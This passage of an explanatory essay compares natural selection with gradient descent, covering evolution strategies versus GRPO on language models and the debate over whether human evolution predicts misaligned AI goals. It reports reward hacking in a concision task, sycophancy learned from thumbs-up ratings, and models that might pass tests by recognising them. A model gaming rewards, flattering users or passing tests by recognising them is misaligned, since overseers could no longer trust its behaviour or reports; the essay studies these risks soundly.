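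g = Py

where P is a symmetric positive-definite matrix. Multiplying by a positive-definite matrix can stretch and turn a vector, but never by 90° or more.

The proof constructs the inverse of P:

M = yyᵀ/(y · g) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

The vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying g by the first term of M gives y, and multiplying it by the other terms gives zero. So Mg = y, and g = M⁻¹y.

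The loss can rise on some steps, as long as it is always lower after some fixed number of steps. Its average over that many steps then falls at every step, and the result applies to this average. For a rule with random updates, the result applies to the average update.

The steps have to be small. The published version, *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent* (2026), gives a counterexample with one weight and the loss −θ + 2 sin θ. A jump from 0 to 2π lowers the loss by 2π, but the slope at 0 is +1, so gradient descent with any positive step size would decrease θ.

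Selection has the same form when fitness is roughly linear over the range of traits in a population. The covariance term in the Price equation then equals the matrix of trait variances and covariances times the gradient of relative fitness. This matrix is positive-definite if the population varies in every direction of trait space. The biologist Steven Frank has used the Price equation in a similar way to compare natural selection with learning algorithms such as SGD and Adam.

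Rules of this form all improve the score if their steps are small enough, but they can reach different solutions. Suppose the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again starts at (0, 0) and trains on the input (1, 2) with target 5. The downhill direction is then always a multiple of (1, 2):

| Direction of update | Matrix P, row by row | Final weights | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), gradient descent | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
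| (1, 1), sign descent | (1, 0), (0, ½) | (5/3, 5/3) | 1.67 |
| (0, 1), second weight only | (2, −1), (−1, 1) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

In this model, for every zero-loss solution, some rule of the same form leads to it. Any solution has w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the straight path to it from (0, 0) is less than 90° from (1, 2). We therefore can't rule out any solution just by knowing that a process steadily improves its score. To predict which one it reaches, we need to know the matrix, which differs between selection and gradient descent and can change during a run.

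### Evolution strategies on language models

Researchers can now compare the two kinds of training on the same language model, task and reward. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights using an evolution strategy (ES). At each step, the method makes N = 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise εᵢ to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then updates the original:

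θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here α is the step size and Zᵢ is a copy's score, rescaled so that the 30 scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model moves towards noise that scored above average and away from noise that scored below average. Unlike in the parent-and-mutant model, every mutant contributes to the next generation.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, ES improved accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. PPO improved it by 17.9 points and GRPO by up to 21.4.

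Two later studies found much smaller or opposite differences. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested a newer model. Their accuracies on Countdown were:

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
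|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Same | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Same | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6% | 74.5% |

For the Llama model, the two studies' results agree for ES but not for GRPO, which suggests that Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs could have been better. Across four tasks and two models, Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of eight comparisons. They describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but the gap for Llama on Countdown was 22 points. Hoy and colleagues found that ES scored higher on all four of their tasks after 300 steps and on three after 100, so neither method is clearly better at raising the score across these studies.

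### How far the weights move

Hoy and colleagues found a much larger difference in the weights. They trained the Qwen3 model on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps for each. ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did, and the two changes were almost perpendicular.

The update rule predicts this distance. If the scores carried no information, each ES step would move every weight by a random amount with variance α²/N. Over T steps and d weights, the expected squared distance would be

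α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. The formula doesn't contain the reward, so random scores would have moved the weights about as far. For a loss with a constant slope, Hoy and colleagues calculate the share of a step's squared length that lies along the gradient. With these settings, that share is at most about 8 parts in a billion.

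ES can still learn despite its random movement through weight space because most directions hardly affect performance on the task. Hoy and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions, and accuracy did not collapse anywhere along it.

### Forgetting

Random movement that doesn't affect the new task can still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. With ES, Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO.

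In Hoy and colleagues' runs, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Using 300 ES steps per task instead of 100 made the model clearly forget earlier tasks. This fits the random-walk account, in which the weights keep drifting after the model has learned the task.

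Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and spread of the weight changes. The direction of the changes also matters, because Hoy and colleagues found that moving the weights in GRPO's direction harmed general abilities more than moving them the same distance in ES's direction or a random one. GRPO still caused less forgetting overall because it moved the weights so little.

### Reward hacking

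The evidence on reward hacking comes from one task, in which Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to output a few nonsensical symbols, unless the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough. ES reached similar rewards without such a penalty, and the researchers saw no hacking in its runs.

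They suggest that ES is less likely to learn hacks because it optimizes reward across many noisy copies of the model. A hack that works only for very particular weights would fail in most of the copies. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it wouldn't apply to a hack that survives small changes to the weights. For example, if most of the copies could hard-code a test result, ES would reinforce those that did so more often, just as a policy gradient would reinforce hard-coding.

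## Arguments from human evolution to trained models

Natural selection and gradient descent can follow the same equation on average and still reach different solutions, so the equation alone doesn't justify conclusions about one from the other. Many people nevertheless expect trained models to resemble humans in one respect, which is that humans mostly want things other than the spread of their genes. The argument goes roughly like this:

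1. Natural selection favoured traits that raised inclusive fitness.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sex and tasty food. Contraception makes this plain, because people use it to have sex without having children.
3. Gradient descent also selects for outward performance, whatever motives produce it.
4. So trained models will want things that their trainers did not choose.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this argument. It calls a trained model a mesa-optimiser if the model itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and it calls the process that trained the model the base optimiser. The inner alignment problem is to make the model's objective match the one used in training. In the human case, natural selection is the base optimiser and a person is the mesa-optimiser. Hubinger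 and colleagues say that not all machine learning systems are mesa-optimisers, so the argument applies only to models that have goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument in chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement to that chapter, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains how the mismatch arises. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could plan for one. A slight instinct to hide nuts helped, so selection produced animals that hide nuts because they want to, not in order to have descendants. Similarly, genes could more easily connect an existing reward system to a sugar detector on the tongue than to the concept of nutrition. Sweetness was correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with reproduction, until people could make sweet, unhealthy food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent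 to strengthen whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away, even if that builds in an unintended drive.

A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* says evolution is worth discussing because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. That makes it hard to ignore, but a single example is limited evidence.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

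The weak conclusion is that selecting for an objective doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it. Humans are a sufficient counterexample, but the conclusion no longer depends on evolution, because the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin are another.

The strong conclusion is that a mismatch is likely or will be extreme. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained "tells you little about what it will want" in other circumstances. Human evolution is only one example, so it can't show how often mismatches occur. It can support the strong conclusion only if whatever caused the mismatch in humans is also present when developers train a model.

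Even if we can't predict a trained model's goals, they aren't necessarily bad. Concluding that they will be terrible requires a further claim about how many of the possible goals are terrible, and such counting arguments need a justified way to weight the possibilities.

Yudkowsky suggested that an alien who knew how human taste evolved would predict that people want bear fat with honey and salt flakes, rather than ice cream. Somebody made the dish and reported liking it in *And it was surprisingly good*. One tasting proves little, but it suggests that knowing how a preference arose may help to predict the general kind of thing an agent will like, even if it doesn't identify the favourite.

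### Did evolution fail?

dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, sets out a common version of the argument in which falling birth rates show that evolution failed to align humans with reproductive fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* denies that it failed. If success means copying human genes, humans have been enormously successful. There are about 8 billion of us and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. The fear about AI is that a mismatch will lead to complete failure, and nothing like that has happened to human genes.

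Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection in *A lot of people want kids*. Sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, although someone who wanted to maximise their number of offspring would gladly pay the bank. Most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that with more technology, people would make even fewer copies of their genes.

The two sides measure different things. The size of the population shows that human desires have so far led to many descendants, while the payments to donors show that few people want descendants for their own sake. Only the evidence about what people want bears on whether a trained model will want what its trainers want. The population size counts against the idea that a mismatch must ruin the original objective, but it is limited reassurance because reliable contraception is recent and birth rates are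 falling.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues against treating fitness as a target. Selection favours particular traits, and the favoured traits change with the environment. A trainer can keep the criterion constant, for example by always selecting for correct classification of pictures. The post concludes that AI systems should be much more likely than humans to do what they were selected for. This is a good argument about behaviour on inputs like the training data, but several rules may satisfy a constant criterion equally well on those inputs and differ on others.

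### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people who reason from human evolution to trained models compare the wrong processes. Evolution produced a brain with a learning process and reward circuits, and the brain then acquired its knowledge and tastes from experience. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step evolution takes. Nearly all of that learning is lost at death unless the person passes it on.

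On this view, gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and evolution corresponds to a search over training recipes. In that search, someone trains a model from scratch, deletes it, and trains the next one with a slightly different recipe.

This changes how to interpret the contraception and ice cream examples. Pope compares a modern person to a new training run on different data, whereas the usual account treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. People come to love ice cream because they eat it and their reward circuits respond. Those circuits contain no representation of inclusive fitness, and evolution doesn't correct what a person learns during their lifetime, even when it reduces their fitness. Pope therefore considers the mismatch between human desires and inclusive fitness an easily predicted result of having two levels of optimisation,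 and not evidence about systems that developers train directly.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that this isn't comforting. If a person's goals depend on the details of their experience, then a model's goals will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. In a comment under the reply, Pope found this objection baffling, since a model's goals could hardly come from anything but its data, training conditions and learning process.

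Mowshowitz's point is a reason to be careful with training data. But it doesn't depend on any facts about human evolution, so it doesn't restore evolution as evidence for the strong conclusion.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman proposes the opposite match, comparing gradient descent to evolution and what a model picks up from its prompt to learning. This comparison also has some merit. The recurrent network that tracked a moving reward with frozen weights had learned to learn, and what a language model works out in one conversation disappears afterwards unless something stores it. Pope's match seems better for predicting preferences that training puts into the weights, but Buckman's could become more useful for predicting how a model's aims might change over a long deployment in which it keeps notes and learns from them.

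### The sharp left turn

Pope's essay is mainly about a different claim, that AI systems will undergo a "sharp left turn". This is a sudden increase in the range of things they can do, at which point the methods that had kept their behaviour acceptable stop working. The argument from evolution is that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards, so AI abilities could do the same during training.

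Pope attributes the rapid growth in human abilities to culture. Before humans began to pass on some of what they learned, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, human abilities could grow rapidly without a sudden improvement in individual brains.

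Pope argues that AI development does not waste learning on a comparable scale. To recreate that waste, a developer would have to build an inner learning process with its own objective, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. In practice, developers put most of their computing power into one large training run. Pope also cites research on meta-learning, in which an outer process trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

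Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own new training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and easier to study in advance.

Mowshowitz thinks Pope's conditions are stricter than necessary. He argues that an inner process would need only enough of an advantage that the outer process couldn't control it, not a billionfold one. He also thinks AI systems that improve AI research or create training data are very similar to humans who teach other humans. Pope answered that his conditions described what it would take to repeat the human mechanism, not every way AI could go wrong.

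They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz points out that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, and people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would have taken this as a good sign for AI. He concludes that observing the opposite must be evidence too. Pope replies that culture made the jump in human abilities nearly certain, whether or not jumps are a general feature of optimisation.

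Some arithmetic shows how far both can be right. Suppose we start with a 20% credence that general causes make such jumps likely in any similar process. Suppose also that these causes would have made the human jump 99% likely. The effect of the evidence then depends on how likely the jump was without them:

| Chance of the human jump without general causes | Credence in general causes after seeing a jump | Credence if there had been no jump |
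|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 71.2% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the actual history is hardly evidence for general causes, even though a slow and steady history would have been strong evidence against them. So Mowshowitz's thought experiment is correct but doesn't show that the human jump should worry us much. How much it should worry us depends on the figure in the first column, which is high only if Pope's account of culture is right.

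Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disputes that account, which he considers between speculative and wrong. Animals already had ways to pass on information without genes, including imitation, parental teaching and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in certain areas of the cortex respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing, which could support a lot of imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that they took so long to evolve to do it.

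Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, which ran faster than the genetic one and found fire, symbolic language and new ways to cooperate. Starting such a search might have required a particular innovation rather than a greater capacity to transmit knowledge, and innovations can arrive suddenly. One reply to Kulveit was that the older channels could not carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. That may be true, but it would make language the crucial step, and language is the kind of innovation that could cause a sudden change.

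Kulveit is sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction. His objection weakens Pope's claim to have fully explained the jump in human capabilities, but it doesn't show that AI development will contain a similar jump. Knowing whether such a jump will happen also wouldn't settle the argument about goals, because a model could acquire an unintended goal while improving gradually or keep its existing goal while improving suddenly.

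### Breeders and children

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano compares training to animal breeding. He considers natural selection a weak analogy because people can deliberately shape how they train a model, as breeders shape their animals. If humans were bred for friendliness and willingness to be corrected, he thinks they would quite likely show those traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the breeders were careful, he thinks this might fail only at abilities far beyond those of current humans.

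Dog breeding partly supports this. Breeders made dogs much friendlier to people than wolves are, and the breeds that attack people are mostly those bred for aggression. Defenders of the original argument reply that breeders control only what they can detect. Selection for hiding from prey left tigers bright orange, which is conspicuous to humans but hard for their prey to tell from green. Bulldogs and pugs have the faces breeders wanted, but they also have trouble breathing. Dog breeders also start with an animal whose traits they know, whereas a large network could vary in ways nobody has thought to check.

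Learning during a human life is closer to gradient descent in other respects. A brain adjusts its connections in response to errors and rewards, and it can learn ideas that no genome contains. Pope prefers this comparison to the one with evolution, which he calls "a stupidly low bar", but he doesn't think either comparison is very informative.

Comparing training to deliberate design doesn't necessarily lead to optimism. One thought experiment replaces evolution with an intelligent designer who gives early humans pain, hunger and a liking for sugar, each for a sensible reason, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. The designer would probably not have foreseen astrology, video games or drugs that suppress the appetite she gave them. By this analogy, people who choose a model's rewards carefully could still be surprised by its goals once it can change its surroundings.

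| Comparison | What it would lead us to expect | Main difference from training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Desires for things that went along with success | Nobody chooses the environment or corrects the result |
| Selective breeding | The traits that breeders select for, with side effects they didn't check | Breeders can't adjust the brain directly |
| Learning within a lifetime | Desires that depend on rewards and experience | Evolved reward circuits are hard to change |

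All three analogies suggest that training will have some unintended results. They differ in how much control over the results they attribute to whoever chooses the training, so whether someone reaches the strong conclusion depends largely on which analogy they use.

### Has the analogy predicted anything else?

If evolution is a good guide to the goals of trained models, we might expect it to be a good guide to other facts about neural networks. Critics ask what it has predicted apart from disaster. Defenders have offered parallels such as these:

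| Neural networks | Evolution |
|---|---|
| A network can fit its training data too closely and do badly elsewhere | A species can adapt to a narrow niche and do badly outside it |
| Training on a new task can erase an old skill | Species lose structures that are no longer useful |
| Training against hostile inputs often lowers ordinary performance | Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out when there is no antibiotic |
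| Learning rates work best in a middle range | So do mutation rates |

The critics reply that people already knew these facts about networks when they drew the parallels. Evolution doesn't help predict how Adam will differ from AdamW, nor does it clearly imply whether the learning rate should fall during training or go up and down. The brain has a better record by this standard. It inspired convolutional networks, and the hippocampus is often cited as a parallel for experience replay, in which an agent trains again on stored memories. Evolution did inspire evolution strategies, but those replace gradient descent and don't explain its results.

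Defenders answer that an analogy can help predict general facts even if it doesn't suggest new architectures. This is possible, but the facts in the table are so general that many other theories would predict them too. Researchers also need the analogy less as they learn more about how networks train.

A correct prediction about motives would be a more relevant success, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer sycophancy as an example. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they argue that models seem to have acquired something like an impulse to flatter, much as squirrels have an impulse to hide nuts. They add that models learn to do whatever makes people press thumbs-up rather than what is good for those people, as theory had long predicted. Models do flatter users, but the reward for thumbs-up ratings is enough to predict this, as with GPT-4o, so sycophancy doesn't show whether the comparison with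 evolution adds anything.

### Which premises survive

Premise 1, that selection favoured inclusive fitness, correctly describes which traits spread, but it doesn't mean that evolution had a fixed goal and tried to give it to us. Premise 2 also holds as a claim about what people want, though human history so far doesn't show that the mismatch with inclusive fitness was disastrous for human genes.

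Premise 3, that gradient descent also selects for outward performance, is true but leaves out most of what distinguishes it from natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe one difference, the density of feedback, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Natural selection could add only a handful of bits to the genome per generation, and the genome has only about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. Gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight on every batch of text. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times as much as the genome.

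People draw opposite conclusions from this. Pope argues that a method with access to a system's internals controls it better than one that can only select on behaviour, even if nobody understands those internals. Yudkowsky and Soares think the narrow genome helped to make humans kind. They argue that genes had no room for a complete guide to when lying pays, so selection sometimes produced people who were really honest. Gradient descent can fit a huge number of separate conversational patterns into a model, so in their view the simpler solution of real honesty is less necessary.

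Dense feedback clearly gives trainers more control over the behaviour they measure. The argument about honesty is more speculative, because networks with spare capacity still tend to favour simple functions, though not always the intended ones.

Trainers also control the data. Evolution couldn't prepare our ancestors for contraception, but a developer who foresees a situation can include it in training, as with the randomly placed coins in CoinRun. This doesn't help with situations nobody foresees, and it can make things worse if the reward is wrong in the new examples.

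Developers can test a model, look at its internal activity, and retrain or discard it. Nothing in human evolution examined people's motives and corrected them before they had children. However, retraining a model on the results of a test selects for passing that test, and a model might pass because it has the intended goal or because it has learned to recognise the test.

Another difference affects the explanation of premise 2. Selection gave squirrels an instinct partly because they had no concept of descendants that selection could have connected to their motives. A language model has read about honesty, helpfulness and its developers' intentions before reinforcement learning begins. That removes one obstacle to giving it the intended goal, although a model can understand a goal without having it. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a model doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk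 people will say. The model has also read about reward, which removes the same obstacle to giving it the unintended goal of getting reward.

Therefore, only the weak form of the conclusion in step 4 holds, that training a model for an objective doesn't guarantee that the objective becomes the model's goal. Unlike evolution, developers can use the feedback, the choice of data and retraining to reduce a mismatch. How well these methods work has to be measured on trained models, because nobody used them in the human case.
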